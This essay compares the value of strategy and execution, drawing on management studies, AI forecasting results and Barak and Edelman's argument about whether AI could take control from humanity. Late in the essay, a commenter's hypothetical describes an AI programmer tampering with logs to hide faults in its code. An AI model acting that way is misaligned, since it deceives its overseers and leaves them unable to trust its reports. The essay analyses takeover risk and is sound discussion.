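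Porter calculates that a rival with a 90% chance of matching any one activity has an 81% chance of matching two and a 66% chance of matching four. He also wants companies to keep a position for ten years or more, because frequent changes leave some activities arranged for the old strategy and some for the new one. A bad choice of position can therefore do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

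Porter bases his argument largely on companies he already knew had done well. He doesn't count the airlines that chose an equally unusual position and went bankrupt, so his cases can't show how often such a choice succeeds.

### The case for everyday management

In 2017 the economists Raffaella Sadun, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen replied that Porter had underrated ordinary competence. They accepted his distinction but denied that good management is easy to copy. General Motors struggled for years to adopt Toyota's production system, mainly because workers and suppliers didn't trust the company. Workers expected that some of them would lose their jobs if productivity rose, so they had little reason to help raise it.

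Sadun, Bloom and Van Reenen based their argument on interviews with managers at more than 12,000 companies in 34 countries. The interviewers scored each company from 1 to 5 on 18 practices in operations, monitoring, target setting and managing staff. About 11% of companies averaged 2 or less, meaning they hardly tracked problems and set almost no targets, and only 6% averaged 4 or more. Roughly 60% of the variation in scores was within countries. Repeated interviews over a decade showed that the differences lasted.

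Companies in the best-managed tenth had 75% higher productivity than those in the worst-managed tenth, grew 25% faster and earned \$15 million more in profit. Management did not necessarily cause these gaps. The best-managed companies also spent ten times as much on research and development, so the two groups differed in more than how they ran their factories. Successful companies may also find it easier to hire good managers. *Management as a Technology* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) attributes about 30% of the differences in productivity between countries to management practices, but this figure depends partly on the paper's model.

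Managers were also poor judges of how well their own companies were managed. Their median rating was 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and their ratings did not correlate with the interviewers' scores. A company may therefore fail to copy a good practice because nobody there thinks it is needed.

Porter's own calculation supports his critics. If a rival has a 90% chance of copying each of 18 practices, its chance of copying all of them is only 15%. Toyota's production system, like Southwest's, consists of activities that reinforce one another. The disagreement is therefore less about whether choice or execution matters more than about which practices a company can adopt one at a time. Companies copy single techniques and machines easily, but they are slow to copy a whole system of working, which relies on trust between people, whether that system is called strategy or management.

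### A trial in Indian textile firms

A randomised trial avoids the problem that good companies differ in many ways at once. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues studied 17 large textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants in total, giving free consulting to some firms and comparing them with the others. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* that the firms had about 270 employees each and average sales of \$7.5 million a year. Many of the plants were dirty and disorganised, and on average 19% of the workforce did nothing but check cloth and mend faults.

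Consultants first spent a month studying every plant, including those in the comparison group, and gave each one a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months in the plants of 11 firms, helping managers introduce 38 standard practices. These included recording faults by type, reviewing the records daily, maintaining machines before they broke down and paying bonuses for good performance.

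Faults fell by about half in the plants that received the extra help, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. J-PAL reports an estimated gain of \$325,000 in annual profit per plant, about 4% of an average firm's sales. Within three years, the firms that received the help had opened more new plants than the others.

The comparison plants also received a diagnosis and recommendations, so the difference between the groups comes from four months of help carrying out the advice. If the diagnosis alone led some comparison plants to improve, the trial understates the total effect of the consulting. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless think the main obstacle was a lack of information, because owners had either never heard of a practice or did not believe it would raise profits. This is consistent with the benefit of practical help if owners doubt a recommendation until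 someone shows them that it works in their own factory.

The consultants did not advise the firms to leave textiles or look for a different kind of customer, so the trial comes close to improving execution while keeping the strategy fixed. But the plants were far from Porter's frontier, and he would also expect large gains for such plants. With only 17 firms, the size of the effect is uncertain.

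In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment to see which practices remained. The treated plants had dropped about half of them but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Firms often blamed the dropped practices on a change of manager or a director who was too busy. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms, which is evidence against the claim that rivals soon copy good operations, at least in this industry. Competition was also too weak to drive badly managed firms out of business, because successful owners lacked the time to run many more plants. The lasting gap in practices does not necessarily mean an equally lasting gap in profits.

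### What a better product idea is worth

An ideal test of the value of a choice would have the same company carry out many different ideas. Quirky, a household products company, came close to this. The public submitted more than 100 product ideas each week, and Quirky developed the best ones and sold them in its own store. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, used Quirky's records to test what they call the sow's ear hypothesis, after the proverb that you can't make a silk purse from a sow's ear.

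*Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017) describes a study of 160 products by Kornish and Ulrich. Kornish and Ulrich showed the original product descriptions to consumers who did not know the products and asked how likely they would be to buy them. They also asked consumer-product experts to estimate how many units each idea would sell. Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher sales. The experts' estimates predicted sales less well and did not reliably predict the number of units sold. A panel of 20 consumers was enough for a useful prediction.

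By the selection formula, the highest-rated of four independent ideas is about one standard deviation better than average. If the Quirky result carried over, a company that picked that idea could sell about 50% more for the price of a small survey. But Quirky may have spent more effort on ideas it liked, in which case the ratings would partly predict how well it carried them out. The 160 ideas had also already been selected from many others, so the study can't show how badly the rejected ones would have sold. Sales remained hard to predict even after Quirky had designed the product, since ratings of the raw ideas predicted how much people would like the final designs more accurately than that liking predicted sales.

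Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate an idea more highly when it is described in more words. A company that collects ideas from AI systems should therefore keep them all to about the same length, or it may select for wordiness.

Companies that sell to other companies, or need years of technical work, can't rely on a panel of shoppers. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, tested whether experts could tell which ventures in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme for entrepreneurs would reach the market. In the published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives judged 537 ventures from short written summaries. The experts never met the founders, and nobody told the founders their ratings, so a high rating could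 not encourage a founder to continue.

The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. The idea may still matter in software, but experts may be unable to recognise a good one on paper, or founders may change it so often that the first version has little to do with the result. A medical device is harder to change once its development is under way, and an expert can at least check whether the technology is plausible. The experts' poor results with consumer products fit Kornish and Ulrich's finding that experts judged such products less well than consumers did.

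Averaging several experts' opinions may also remove the most valuable choices. Gius examined 67 competitions for new ventures and found that disagreement among the judges predicted success for unusual ideas. This fits Porter's view that the best positions often aren't obvious. If every judge likes an idea, competitors have probably thought of it too. A company that lets an AI worker pursue only what all its managers approve would tend to miss the unusual ideas that succeed.

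### Teaching founders to test their plans

Founders can also learn to make better choices. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders took a standard course on developing a business, which covered interviewing customers and building a first version of a product. Half also learned to state why their idea should work, make predictions from this that could prove false, and decide beforehand what result would change their minds.

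For example, a founder who plans to deliver meals to offices might assume that people skip lunch because they lack time. If interviews show that they mostly bring food from home to save money, faster delivery won't help. The founders who learned to test their assumptions this way earned more revenue and switched to a different idea more often.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) later combined four such trials with 759 firms, including the original 116. Founders with the extra training were more likely to abandon their idea, and they tended to make a few major changes instead of none or many. This pattern fits better planning, since it avoids both clinging to a bad idea and changing direction at every disappointment. However, the training may have improved more than the choice of idea, because a founder who tests assumptions about customers may also sell to them better.

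### Why the results don't contradict one another

The consultants in India improved the management of factories that kept making cloth, whereas the Quirky study compared different products that one company developed and sold. Both found a large effect of the factor that varied, but neither can show that the factor held constant matters less. Similarly, the study of gastric bypass surgeons couldn't show that the choice of operation is unimportant, because the surgeons all performed the same one.

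The headline figures can't be compared directly either, because the value of a 17% gain in productivity relative to a 50% gain in sales depends on the company's profit margin. Suppose a company sells \$100,000 of a product a year at a 20% margin, and all its costs grow in proportion to sales. A better idea that raises sales by 50% adds \$10,000 to profit. A better factory that makes the original amount with 17% higher productivity cuts the \$80,000 of costs by about 15%, or \$11,600. At a 40% margin, the better idea adds \$20,000 and the better factory \$8,700. The better idea becomes worth more at a margin of about 23%.

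Selling another copy of a program costs very little, so by this reasoning a software company gains more from a popular product than from lower costs, while a textile mill with thin margins gains more from better operations. The calculation assumes that a better idea raises sales by the same percentage for both companies, which nobody has tested.

A direct comparison would divide similar firms into four groups that get help choosing products, help running their operations, both, or neither. Few studies vary both kinds of help. The group with both would also show whether the effects multiply, as in Kremer's model, so that good management is worth more to a company with a good strategy. Sadun, Bloom and Van Reenen seem to expect something like this, since they call management a complement to strategy and not a replacement for it.

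### AI as an adviser and as a shopkeeper

An AI adviser proposes plans, but the owner still chooses what to do. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions through WhatsApp. They found no clear effect on average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

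Otis and colleagues found that more and less successful owners asked about similar things and received similar advice. The difference in their results seems to have come from which suggestions they picked and how they put them into practice. An assistant might suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product in one answer, and an owner with thin margins who picks the lower prices may lose money.

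This is a problem for Drexler's idea that AI systems can suggest excellent options while people keep the decision, because the people who most needed good advice were worse at using it. But the trial can't separate picking a suggestion, which is planning, from putting it into practice, which is execution. The results for the two groups are also less certain than an average over all the owners. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might offer fewer harmful suggestions.

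In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of \$100 for soft drinks that cost about \$15. These were failures of everyday management, and even an excellent choice of products would not have made up for them.

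The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The company had switched to newer models, added better tools and appointed a second AI agent as chief executive. It thought the chief executive had helped little, because that agent approved most requests to give customers lenient terms. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seemed to help more. Anthropic made these changes together, so their separate effects are uncertain. The shop is also too small to test Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI will have less of an advantage over people as a chief executive than as an engineer. A shopkeeper can see within days that it is selling at a loss, whereas it took years to see that Southwest had chosen its routes well.

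## Long horizons and the limits of prediction

If it takes years to see whether a company chose the right strategy, a brilliant strategist may do hardly better than a competent one, because neither can foresee what customers, rivals and governments will do in the meantime. Even if AI systems became far more intelligent than humans, humans could then keep making the long-range decisions and lose little. In 2022 Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, used this argument to dispute the fear that AI systems will take control from humanity.

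### Two competing firms

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits as soon as it exists. Winning a game of chess is a short-term goal, and so is designing a bridge, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's market value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

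Barak and Edelman accept that developers may one day build powerful AI systems with long-term goals, but they think such a system would have to compete with humans who have AI help. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm wins decisively only if its chief executive chooses much better strategies than a well-advised human would.

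Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to bring "diminishing returns" as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does, but for a day several months ahead neither can do much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of economies and companies, where many people react to one another. They therefore think that AI will have its greatest advantage in tasks with a moderate horizon, and that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

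Barak and Edelman also describe what a superhuman strategy might look like. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a person can follow the reasoning and check the market share later. A strategy that no human could have found might have no explanation a person could follow, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves and replies can justify. The company would have to carry it out blindly for years. They doubt that a board would agree to this, or that such elaborate plans would survive the unpredictability of the real world.

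Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the programs became much stronger, presumably because the human would add nothing. The human chief executive might also come to add nothing to the firm, so Barak and Edelman's case depends on business being less predictable than chess.

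A reader of Barak and Edelman objected that scientists have long-term goals too. How far ahead people plan depends more on the decision than on their job title. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

### Swedish test scores

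As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite tests that the Swedish army gave to young men before military service. The table shows the average cognitive score of men who later entered each occupation, in standard deviations above the average for all men.

| Occupation | Cognitive score |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
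| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

If leading a large organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. The doctors score higher than the executives, although the executives make decisions with longer horizons.

But these scores describe the people who get the job, so they don't show how much more ability would improve performance. Another reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that if any other quality matters, selecting for it lowers the average cognitive score, even if cognitive ability always helps. Suppose an executive's performance is 0.25 times cognitive ability plus 0.97 times everything else, such as persistence and knowledge of the industry, and these qualities are independent of cognitive ability.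 If boards always appoint the best of a thousand people, their appointees will average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in performance, but only 0.25 × 3.24, or about 0.81, in cognitive ability. That nearly matches the Swedish figure, even though more cognitive ability always improves performance in this example. An AI system that equalled a human executive in everything else and was six standard deviations ahead in cognitive ability would perform 1.5 standard deviations better.

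In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied the same kind of test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. Army psychologists had also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings had nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, the interview rating and height.

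Adams and colleagues found that the relationship between ability and pay stayed close to a straight line even among the highest scorers, whom they split into groups of about 1% of men each. It might have flattened there if ability stopped being useful above some level. But all three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay. Among executives who had moved between companies, those with higher cognitive scores had slightly worse operating results, perhaps because struggling companies look for cleverer leaders. These are correlations, so they don't show how much a more intelligent executive would improve a given company, and they are even weaker evidence about abilities outside the human range.

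Barak and Edelman thought it implausible that companies might be better off hiring more intelligent executives, given how much they already pay executives. But markets don't always correct such mistakes. Textile firms in India, for example, left profitable practices unused for years.

### Whether better judgement reaches further

In a reply to Barak and Edelman, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy rejected their comparison with chaotic systems. The weather stays within bounds, so the temperature on a July day five years from now will probably be close to the July average. Today's measurements don't help predict that temperature. Wealth and technology have no such average, at least not yet. After 50 years, a country that grows by 3% a year will be over 60% richer than if it had grown by 2%. A planner who can raise the growth rate can therefore influence the distant future without predicting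 particular events.

Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which over the long run is just noise. Kosoy replied that processes run on many timescales at once, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do now. Neither offered measurements of how much further ahead a better planner can predict.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that returns to intelligence are greatest at middle horizons. All planners predict the very near future well and the very distant future poorly, so their accuracy differs most in between. Suppose an ordinary planner's predictive validity halves with every year of horizon and a better planner's halves every five years.

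| Years ahead | Ordinary planner | Better planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The better planner's advantage eventually disappears, as Barak and Edelman expect, but how far ahead that happens depends on the better planner. If that planner's validity halved every 20 years, the difference at ten years would be 0.71 instead of 0.25. Concluding that a decade is too far ahead for superior intelligence to help requires assuming that no planner could see much further than humans do. One commenter thought the claim implied that humans are already close to the best possible strategists.

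A smaller advantage in validity can also be worth more money, because the results of different strategies diverge over time. Suppose a company is choosing among ten strategies, and the standard deviation of their values is \$1 million after one year and \$10 million after ten. By the selection formula, the better planner's advantage is worth 0.37 × \$1 million × 1.54, or about \$0.6 million, at one year. At ten years it is worth 0.25 × \$10 million × 1.54, or about \$3.9 million, even though both planners predict much less accurately.

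### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Good evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce because a proper experiment must last as long as the period being forecast. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes writers on both sides for usually listing a few old predictions that came true or a few that failed.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, found that the specialists could still distinguish countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that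 would not, even 25 years ahead.

Accuracy falls at different speeds for different subjects, and expert knowledge can remain useful for decades. But *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* notes that the study covered only two topics, both slow-moving. Tetlock and colleagues chose such topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. Predicting what a phone manufacturer's customers will buy in 25 years is much harder.

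Skill makes a large difference over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study which found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Their horizon was five times as long, as in the invented table, but 300 days is still short for a company's strategy.

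### AI forecasters in 2026

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional human forecasters were still better than AI models, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. By July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems already matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

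*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity between AI systems and humans means the difference was too small to detect statistically. The forecaster compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, which don't prove that AI systems are the equals of humans. The main advantage of AI systems is research, since they can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

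These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would do well at moderate horizons. They also weaken any argument for a human chief executive that assumes people are better judges of politics and society, at least over a few months. They provide little evidence about longer horizons, because the questions in the Cup had to have an answer by the end of the season.

Planners also need forecasts of what will happen *if* they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had not yet caught up with the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, companies that open a branch in Germany may be likely to grow afterwards because healthy companies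 tend to open branches, but an owner needs to know how much growth the branch would cause.

AI systems will also answer long-range questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds, but nobody will know for years how good its long-range estimates are.

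Developers can learn faster by giving an AI system only the data that was available at some past date, asking it about later events, then changing its instructions and running it again without any memory of the first attempt. But this is a fair test only if the underlying language model's training data doesn't include the outcome. To practise ten-year forecasts this way, developers would need a model trained only on text from more than ten years ago.

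### What reinforcement learning has changed

Some of Barak and Edelman's expectations were about how developers would train AI systems. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. This is now out of date, because AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through mathematical problems and write software. OpenAI's o1 was an early example.

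Barak and Edelman also expected the learning signal to shrink exponentially as tasks grew longer. If a system has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it finishes a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it is rarely rewarded and learns slowly. The size of this obstacle depends on how capable the system is when training begins. A language model already trained on a lot of text may have only a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake per step, in which case it finishes about 90% of the time. Developers can also let a system try a programming task thousands of times, and even a 0.6% success rate gives about six successes per thousand attempts.

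Their claim about strategy has held up better. They define writing a program that passes its tests as a short-term goal, no matter how many steps it takes. Reinforcement learning works for such goals because developers can reset the task and score the result soon, whereas nobody can run the same company through the same decade a thousand times. In the discussion of the essay, Barak expected the horizon at which training is economical to stay far shorter than a plan to take over the world requires. That expectation still seems reasonable.

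A system trained on short tasks may still develop long-term goals. A commenter on Barak and Edelman imagined an AI programmer that hides faults in its code by tampering with the logs. Weeks later the developers notice and train the system not to do this. It may learn to be honest, but it may instead learn to care whether anyone will *ever* find out, a long-term goal that nobody intended. The commenter guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Another participant objected that this would require businesses to ignore a danger that was costing them money.

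### Doing better without predicting better

A planner can get better results than another who predicts equally badly by correcting mistakes sooner. If a venture has a 60% chance of failing and a failing venture loses \$1 million a month, recognising failure after six months instead of 18 saves \$12 million when the venture fails, or \$7.2 million on average.

Tiny advantages in prediction can also add up. Someone who wins 51% of even bets is barely better off than a coin-tosser after one bet, but has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and about 98% after 10,000. One of Preseen's developers turned \$35 into \$1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times, although anyone who wins that much has probably also been lucky. A chief executive makes too few major strategic decisions for such an advantage to show reliably, but makes pricing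 and hiring decisions much more often. Even a small advantage may matter in a competitive market. One commenter suggested that almost everyone might use AI systems with long-term goals if their advantage over other systems matched the gain from a 50% increase in computing power.

In other jobs, neither the planner nor the worker can change the outcome much. Suppose a town holds an outdoor music festival, and the organiser has to choose the weekend six months ahead. The festival makes \$200,000 if the weather is dry and loses \$100,000 if it rains. Dry and wet weather are equally likely, so the average profit is \$50,000. A better planner would add \$4,000 by avoiding the weekend of a big football match, and better staff would add \$6,000 by shortening the queues.

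The swap comparison classifies this festival as execution-bound, but the label is of little use because replacing both the planner and the staff would add \$10,000, while the weather changes the result by \$300,000. Unpredictability limits the festival, making it a third case besides planning-bound and execution-bound work.

Work is planning-bound if an available planner would do much better, not if doing better would take clairvoyance. Organising the event is therefore not planning-bound, even though the choice of weekend looks decisive afterwards. If it rained on the chosen weekend and stayed dry on the next, the organiser would have been \$300,000 better off waiting a week. Someone who knew the weather on four possible weekends in advance would make about \$181,000 on average. But no planner knows this six months ahead, so in the selection formula $\sigma$ is large and $\rho$ is close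 to zero for everyone.

If this were the organiser's only decision, leaving it to a human would reduce the average profit very little, however intelligent the available AI systems were. But suppose the organiser can hire a large tent for \$30,000, and the festival would then make \$130,000 in the rain, before subtracting the cost of the tent. Hiring the tent raises the average profit from \$50,000 to \$135,000. If the organiser instead pays \$5,000 for the right to hire it three days ahead, when the forecast is reliable, the average rises to \$145,000. The weather is still as unpredictable in March, but the festival is now planning-bound, because a planner who thinks of the tent does far better than one who doesn't.

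Wide variation in results alone therefore does not show that a better strategist would add little. It also matters whether some plan works well in most possible futures, and whether the present planner would find it. A human with a good AI adviser might do nearly as well here as an AI planner, since the adviser could explain the case for a tent in one sentence.
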